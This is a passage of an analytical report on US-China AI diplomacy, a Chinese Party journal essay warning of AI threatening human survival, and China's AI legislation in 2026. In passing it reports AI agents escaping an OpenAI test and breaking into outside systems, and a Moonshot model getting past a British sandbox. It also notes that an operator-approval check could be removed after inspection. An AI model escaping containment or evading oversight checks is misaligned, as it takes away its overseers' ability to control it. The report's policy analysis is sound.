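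A promise of human control is even harder to check. Two drones may be identical except for a line of software that makes one wait for an operator's approval, and engineers could remove that line an hour after an inspector watched the drone wait. Even records of real approvals would not show how carefully an officer had considered each target. A log would list a human decision for every target even if the officer approved 100 an hour, which leaves 36 seconds for each.

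An inspector with enough access to test a model thoroughly might also be able to steal it or learn how to defeat the weapon that uses it. Checking a missile carries less of this risk because the inspector does not need its design. Washington and Beijing accuse each other's companies and agencies of spying on AI, so both would hesitate to give inspectors that much access.

Large data centres are the best equivalent of missile silos. They use a lot of electricity, are visible in satellite images, and contain chips that inspectors could count. This could help detect a secret attempt to train a very large model, but it would not show what the chips were computing. A developer could also give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of a tested model, which is a short code calculated from the model's file. An inspector could later use it to confirm that a system was running exactly that model. This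 would reveal whether the model in that system had been replaced, but not whether a different model was running elsewhere.

### Steps that need little trust

An incident channel can be useful even without inspectors. Suppose agents like those that escaped from OpenAI's test in July had broken into a Chinese power company. Beijing would see an attack from American computers and might reasonably suspect the American government. Washington could use the channel to tell Beijing quickly that nobody had ordered the attack, which machines were involved and how to block them. Chinese engineers could check those details against their own records, and Washington would have good reason to tell the truth because it would want to avoid retaliation.

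The idea has a precedent in a 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to notify each other immediately of an accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve the detonation of a nuclear weapon. An AI incident can be harder to notice than a nuclear accident, and OpenAI took days to connect its own agents to the break-in. A government cannot warn anyone about an incident that its companies have not noticed or reported, so each country would need reporting rules for the channel to work. A government could also present a deliberate attack as an accident, though sharing technical details would make this harder.

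As of 17 November, the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A workable agreement would have to name an office on each side that answers at any hour and define what triggers an alert, such as an AI system entering foreign computers without a person's instruction. It would also have to set a deadline for the first message that applies even if the sender does not yet know the cause.

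Shared test methods are the other promising step, and Bessent's speech suggests that Washington was open to them. Engineers in both countries could run the same test for resistance to shutdown on their own models and compare the results without handing the models over. A government could falsify the results it shared, but it would still learn about its own systems. The countries would have to choose the tests carefully, because a good test of hacking ability can also teach people how to hack.

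American engineers can already check some of this by downloading a leading open-weight Chinese model and repeating the tests, much as Britain's AI Security Institute did when it tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. Chinese engineers cannot do the same with closed or unreleased American models. China therefore has more to gain from a promise to share results, while the United States has more ways to check whether such a promise is kept. None of this applies to the models that either country's armed forces keep to themselves.

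Former American officials told Chow that the talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and weaknesses. Chinese officials can expect to learn the same about the United States, so both sides have reason to keep attending while saying as little as possible.

Politics could stop the talks at any time, as it stopped the nuclear consultations in 2024. Xi asked Trump in Shenzhen to avoid large disruptions over Taiwan. A telephone line for AI incidents would also be useless if one side did not answer. When the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a call between the defence ministers and China declined. The two governments could easily test whether the AI channel would do better by having one side send an unannounced message at three in the morning and time the reply.

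## November 2026: the Party's journal warns of a threat to human survival

On 16 November 2026, three days before Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen, *Qiushi* published an essay by Qing Yuan (2026), *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* (roughly, "How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance"). Qing wrote that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraint and that AI might come to threaten human survival, but did not ask anyone to slow down.

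### One sentence about survival

The warning is a single sentence in an essay of several thousand characters. Qing Yuan states as fact that there are already signs (已有…迹象) of frontier models breaking free of human constraints. The other claims are about what may happen during a 智能爆发 (*zhineng baofa*). AI may develop goals that people did not expect, and major risks to human survival may even (甚至可能) appear.

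Qing Yuan does not name a model, company or incident. OpenAI's escaped agents are the most likely example, since a commentator on the journal's website had written about them in July. "Signs" is a fair word for that evidence, because the agents broke out of a test but people stopped them.

The phrase 智能爆发 can be translated as "intelligence explosion", a term that the British mathematician I. J. Good introduced in 1965 for recursive self-improvement that makes machines far more intelligent than humans. But 爆发 is also the ordinary word for the outbreak of a war or the eruption of a volcano, and Chinese journalists use it for any sudden boom. If Qing Yuan used it in that sense, the phrase means a "burst" of progress in AI, which human engineers might be driving and could presumably stop.

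"Intelligence explosion" is probably the better translation. In the paragraph before the warning, Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents already show features of continuous self-evolution (持续自我进化), and that conventional tests cannot predict the limits of their abilities. Western writers on AI safety have for decades described the same sequence of self-improvement, unexpected goals and a threat to survival. But Qing Yuan does not define the phrase or explain how the process would work, so an official could read the sentence as a warning about fast progress in general.

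TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee, had described much the same danger in more detail in its safety frameworks. But *Qiushi*'s readers are Party officials, most of whom have no reason to read a technical framework.

### Why one country cannot cope alone

Qing Yuan argues for cooperation between governments, and uses the warning about survival to support that argument. The essay begins by saying that AI is hard to govern because the technology changes while regulators are still studying it, and because its dangers cross borders. According to Qing Yuan, criminals in 2026 used AI to fake recordings of politicians in several places, and to attack water and electricity systems in a number of cities. Investigators traced the attacks to several countries. Qing Yuan does not name the cities, which makes the claim hard to check.

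Qing Yuan repeats the familiar warning that military AI could lead to hurried decisions and accidental escalation, and adds that international law does not settle who is guilty when an AI weapon's actions amount to a war crime. The sentence on human survival comes next. Qing Yuan concludes from the whole list that no country can control these risks, or handle an emergency, alone.

Two further difficulties concern fairness and values. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures that a few developed countries have 87% of large models, 86% of AI start-ups and 91% of the industry's venture capital. China counts itself as a developing country and presumably accounts for much of the rest, so the figures are better evidence of a gap in Africa and South Asia than in China. On values, Qing Yuan claims that Americans and Europeans start from individual rights, while developing countries also weigh the public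 interest and want a fair chance to develop. Governments therefore agree on broad principles, according to Qing Yuan, but not on where to draw ethical red lines for weapons, deepfakes or data.

In the second part of the essay, Qing Yuan criticizes existing institutions. Negotiating one technical standard can take years. Governments disagree about which software flaws companies must report and how serious a flaw must be before it has to be reported. Qing Yuan says that in 2026 a single flaw in a widely used open-source model harmed companies in dozens of countries, and that incompatible reporting rules delayed the response. The United Nations, regional bodies and industry alliances hold separate discussions with little coordination.

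Qing Yuan then blames "individual countries" (个别国家), plainly meaning the United States, for treating AI as a security matter, imposing round after round of export controls, and forming small clubs outside the United Nations. According to Qing Yuan, these policies have destroyed trust between major powers and so blocked work on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment.

This complaint is more specific than Xi's in July, because two governments would need joint risk assessment if they feared an intelligence explosion. It is partly true, since Chinese officials are less likely to share test results with a government that is trying to slow their companies down. But the controls do not stop China from testing its own models and publishing the results, and Qing Yuan does not suggest that China start by doing so.

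### Remedies without a pause

Qing Yuan's remedies follow Xi's four proposals from Shanghai, which Qing Yuan calls the fundamental guide. Engineers should develop and share better tools for finding flaws, tracing their origin and detecting deepfakes. Governments should build systems for monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and keep AI under human control at all times. Rich and capable countries should help poorer ones with training, simple applications and computing power. The call for help with computing power goes beyond Xi's speech, in which he promised none.

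Qing Yuan wants safety work to advance in step (同步推进) with innovation. If technology is running ahead of governance, a regulator can speed up governance or slow down the technology, and Qing Yuan considers only the first. The essay does not call for a pause, inspections, or limits on model capabilities or training compute. It also does not ask developers to prove, before training a model, that they can contain it. The essay says governments should leave industry "reasonable room for experiment" (合理试验空间).

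Qing Yuan says they should also draw safety red lines, but does not say where. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 had proposed one, that AI should not improve itself without explicit human approval. That line would matter now if advanced agents are already evolving continuously, as Qing Yuan believes.

Qing Yuan argues that one country's failure can endanger all the others, yet asks governments to respect each country's right to choose how it governs AI. Both are standard Chinese positions. They are mostly compatible on deepfakes or data protection, where a country with weak rules harms mostly its own people. But they are harder to reconcile when a model could threaten everyone, because other countries would have good reason to insist on a minimum standard.

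Qing Yuan recommends that international cooperation begin with less sensitive subjects: climate warnings, public health monitoring, disaster rescue and everyday services. Rival governments often start this way. Officials who have built a flood-warning system together know whom to call and have some evidence that the other side keeps its promises. A failed attempt at an ambitious treaty could leave the two sides trusting each other less than before.

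But people don't learn how to detect or stop a model that resists shutdown by building a flood-warning system, and building trust this way takes years. Such a slow approach is hard to reconcile with a claim that models are already escaping their constraints. Qing Yuan does not mention that Beijing and Washington had already gone further in September by agreeing on an incident channel.

The essay most likely does not call for a pause for political reasons. Xi had not proposed one, and a writer who did so in the Party's journal would have been correcting him in public. China also had less to gain than the United States from stopping while its models were behind. Both explanations are inferences, since Qing Yuan makes neither point.

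### How much authority the essay has

*Qiushi* gives no post or institution for Qing Yuan, which is probably a pen name. Party publications often sign group-written articles with an invented name that has a second meaning when read aloud. *People's Daily* uses Ren Zhongping, which sounds like a short form of "important *People's Daily* commentary", and *Qiushi* has long used Qiu Shi, a near-homophone of its own title. Qing Yuan (青原) sounds like 清源, "to clear the source", half of an idiom about setting things right from the root. In 2010 *People's Daily* published a series on political reform under the name Zheng Qingyuan, a pun on the whole idiom.

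If Qing Yuan is a name of this kind, the editors or a Party department endorse the essay more strongly than they would an outside professor's. Yang Jianlei's piece in the sister journal *Hongqi Wengao*, for example, carried his own name and university. A pen name also lets the leadership distance itself from the essay, because nobody of known rank has signed it. The essay ranks well below a speech by Xi, and below articles signed by *Qiushi*'s editorial department.

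On 27 November, *Qiushi*'s website published a long excerpt under the title "What practical challenges does global AI governance face?" It kept the sentence on human survival unchanged, so the journal's staff were evidently comfortable with the warning. The excerpt covers the opening and the four challenges, then links to the full text. It omits the parts on the failings of existing institutions and on remedies, which contain the attack on export controls and the demand for human control. Qing Yuan therefore seems more alarmed and less hostile to Washington in the excerpt than in the full essay. The editors may simply have wanted the first part of a three-part essay for a short explainer.

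Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called the passage the strongest language on existential risk he had seen in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence*. The other texts of 2026 support his comparison. Qing Yuan combined fairly strong language with fairly high rank. Xi spoke with more authority in July but did not mention survival or AI improving itself. TC260 wrote about both in September, but it is only a committee of experts.

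Others can reasonably answer that the essay changes no policy. It gives no orders to ministries or individual officials, and nearly all its recommendations were already official policy. When Xi met Trump three days later, he repeated his call for human control of AI, but the Chinese summary of the meeting contains nothing about an intelligence explosion or human survival.

The two views are compatible, since a text can use new language without announcing new policy. Such language matters mostly for how it may influence later policy. *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* uses Sheehan's phrase "world of ideas" for the scholars and experts whose arguments inspire and frame Chinese policy before officials write it. An official who wants a rule on models that copy themselves can now cite the Central Committee's journal to a colleague who thinks the danger is science fiction.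 Whether anyone will do so is unknown. The same warning in a Politburo summary, a speech by Xi or a draft law would be better evidence of a change in policy.

### A scientist who would slow down

The Party press had discussed the same danger ten months earlier and reached a different conclusion. On 9 January 2026, *People's Daily* published a conversation about superintelligence between one of its commentators, Peng Fei, and Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who had signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk. Peng began by contrasting people's enthusiasm for general AI with their attitude to superintelligence. A month later, *China Daily* printed excerpts in English as *Superintelligence development*, subtitled "Better slow than sorry" (Zeng, 2026).

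Zeng distinguishes sharply between AGI and superintelligence. He describes AGI as a tool that approaches or matches human intelligence and has many good uses. Superintelligence, in his view, would surpass people in every respect and be more like a living being, with its own consciousness and thoughts that people could not follow. He warns that such a powerful system could magnify even a small difference between its goals and human values into a catastrophe.

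This distinction lets Zeng be cautious about superintelligence without opposing the state's plans for AI in factories and hospitals. But it depends on a clear boundary between AGI and superintelligence. If AGI can do AI research, a developer who builds it may soon have superintelligence as well. Zeng's emphasis on consciousness is also unnecessary to his argument, since a system could pursue a harmful goal very effectively without being conscious.

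Zeng is more specific than Qing Yuan about the technical problem. Developers now shape a model's behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate its answers and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Zeng expects this to fail for superintelligence. He does not give the reason in the excerpts, but a common one is that people cannot rate an answer they do not understand. He would rather have AI develop its own moral intuition, empathy and altruism than obey external rules. This is more an ideal than a method, and nobody yet has a reliable way to tell an AI that has morals from one that imitates them.

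Zeng wants safety to be the first priority, and says developers should not lower safeguards for fear of weakening a model. TC260 later called innovation the "first priority". Zeng also opposes an arms race, and thinks one country might build the first superintelligence alone but making it safe for everyone will take cooperation. He places the greatest responsibility on the countries with the most advanced AI, which would include China. He concludes that it is better to "slow down a bit" and lay a solid foundation for safety.

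| | Zeng Yi, January 2026 | Qing Yuan, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who is speaking | A named scientist, in an interview | Probably a pen name, in the Party's theory journal |
| Timing of the danger | When superintelligence arrives | Signs already visible in frontier models |
| Pace of development | Slow down a little | Governance should keep up |
| Who is responsible | Countries with advanced AI | Every country, with the most blame for those that impose export controls |

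The Party press thus carried an argument for slowing down in 2026, but the argument was Zeng's own, and China Daily added a note that the views did not necessarily represent the paper's. The November warning was closer to a statement by the journal itself than the January one, which came from one scientist, but it did not include the proposal to slow down.

### What the planning agency promised

The NDRC had set out the government's plans two weeks before the essay, at a press conference on 3 November. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy director of its innovation and high-tech department, said the state would speed up "basic, comprehensive" AI legislation (基础性综合性立法) and improve the laws on data, computing power, algorithms and important uses of AI. Caixin quotes Wang as promising safety standards and ethical rules for the full life cycle of AI.

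Full life-cycle standards could close the gap that the generative AI rules leave for unreleased models. A standard that covered training and testing could require developers to isolate a dangerous model and keep a working way to stop it. Wang did not say whether the standards would do this, or whether companies would have to follow them. In August, a vice minister said China had already formulated nearly 200 key AI standards, according to *China has formulated nearly 200 key standards for AI sector* (2026).

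The NDRC also wants developers and operators themselves to disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to an article on the news portal 凤凰网. The incident channel with Washington needs such reporting rules. Much would depend on details that Wang left open, such as the deadline, the penalty for not reporting, and whether a company must report a near miss inside its laboratory.

In return, Wang offered companies transition periods and guidance to reduce the cost of compliance, regulatory sandboxes for particular industries, and regular reviews to remove outdated rules. Sina reported that the same press conference also promoted AI Plus, with more detailed plans for key industries. The government was thus preparing both to regulate AI and to spread it faster, much as Qing Yuan would recommend.

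The resemblance is even closer on international risk. In remarks carried by Sina Finance, Wang said that several AI safety incidents had occurred around the world in 2026 and that no single company, industry or country could solve the problem. Wang asked for shared safety standards and for cooperation on reporting flaws, issuing risk warnings and responding to risks. Wang also said that a Chinese model had recently helped deal with an international emergency, which was probably the break-in at Hugging Face. None of the remarks in these reports concerned human survival or AI that improves itself.

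The 凤凰网 article shows how Chinese media presented the plans at home. It attributes their timing to accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, and describes China's safety framework, most of which did not exist yet, as one of the most comprehensive in the world. It mentions Moonshot as a rival to the American companies, but not that one of Moonshot's models had got past a British test sandbox in August.

### Where the AI law stands

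China had no comprehensive national AI law in early November 2026, according to Caixin. Officials had spent the year promising to work faster on one:

| Date in 2026 | Body | Position |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | Legislature's Standing Committee | Step up research on AI legislation |
| 11 May | State Council | Speed up comprehensive legislation on the "healthy development" of AI |
| 11 May | Legislature's Standing Committee | Research and draft, then review "as circumstances allow" |
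| 31 July | NDRC | Speed up the legislative process for an AI law |
| 21 August | Legislature's Standing Committee | Ten bills for the coming session, none of them on AI |
| 3 November | NDRC | Speed up "basic, comprehensive" legislation |

The work advanced between March and May, when the Standing Committee moved from research to research and drafting. MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026) summarizes the earlier commitment, and the newspaper Legal Daily quotes both May plans. The State Council and the NDRC sounded more eager than the legislature. The Standing Committee treated AI as a preparatory item, which it could postpone without breaking a promise. The August list, published by *People's Daily*, included bills on farmland, bankruptcy and water.

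The phrase "healthy development" suggests a law meant to promote AI as well as restrain it. The State Council's plan also covers data property rights and supply chain security, according to MLex's *China State Council puts AI, cybersecurity legislation on 2026 agenda* (2026). At the July press conference, NDRC spokesman Jiang Yi said AI should be led by people, serve people and be good to them. He also cited an estimate that a national computing network would bring 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment by 2030, and warned against rushing in all at once to build it, as Hong Kong Economic Journal's *AI法丨發改委:加快立法進程 應對AI衝擊經濟和就業* reports. According to TMTPost, he also wanted the "thousand-li horse" of AI to run both fast and steadily. Xi had used a similar image two weeks earlier.

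Zhi Zhenfeng, a law professor at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, defended the slow pace to Legal Daily. He said China first makes narrow rules for urgent problems, such as the misuse of face recognition, and will pass a single AI law when conditions are ripe. Before then, he said, lawmakers must understand how AI develops, how industries use it and how well the existing rules work. He fears that a general law written too early would cover everything in principles too vague to apply.

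This is a sensible way to regulate products that cause visible, limited harm, because officials can learn from each case. It is less suited to the danger Qing Yuan describes. Officials write narrow rules after a problem appears, and a threat to human survival might leave them no chance to do so. Zhi's first condition may also never be met if the technology keeps changing as fast as *Qiushi* says.

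His own priorities for the next three to five years are mostly economic, beginning with clearer rights over training data. But he would also move algorithm registration, transparency and security assessment from ministry rules into higher-ranking law, which would give regulators more authority over companies and could strengthen human control. Dai Xin, a vice dean of Peking University's law school, wants the law to specify who decides each kind of question and by what procedure. Such a law could settle who may order a developer to shut a model down in an emergency, which the Five-Year Plan left open.

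A Chinese bill normally goes through three readings, and the Standing Committee usually meets every two months. If the committee received an AI bill in December 2026, the law could pass in about April 2027 at the earliest. Scholars at Zhejiang University published their own proposed text in October, but it has no official standing.
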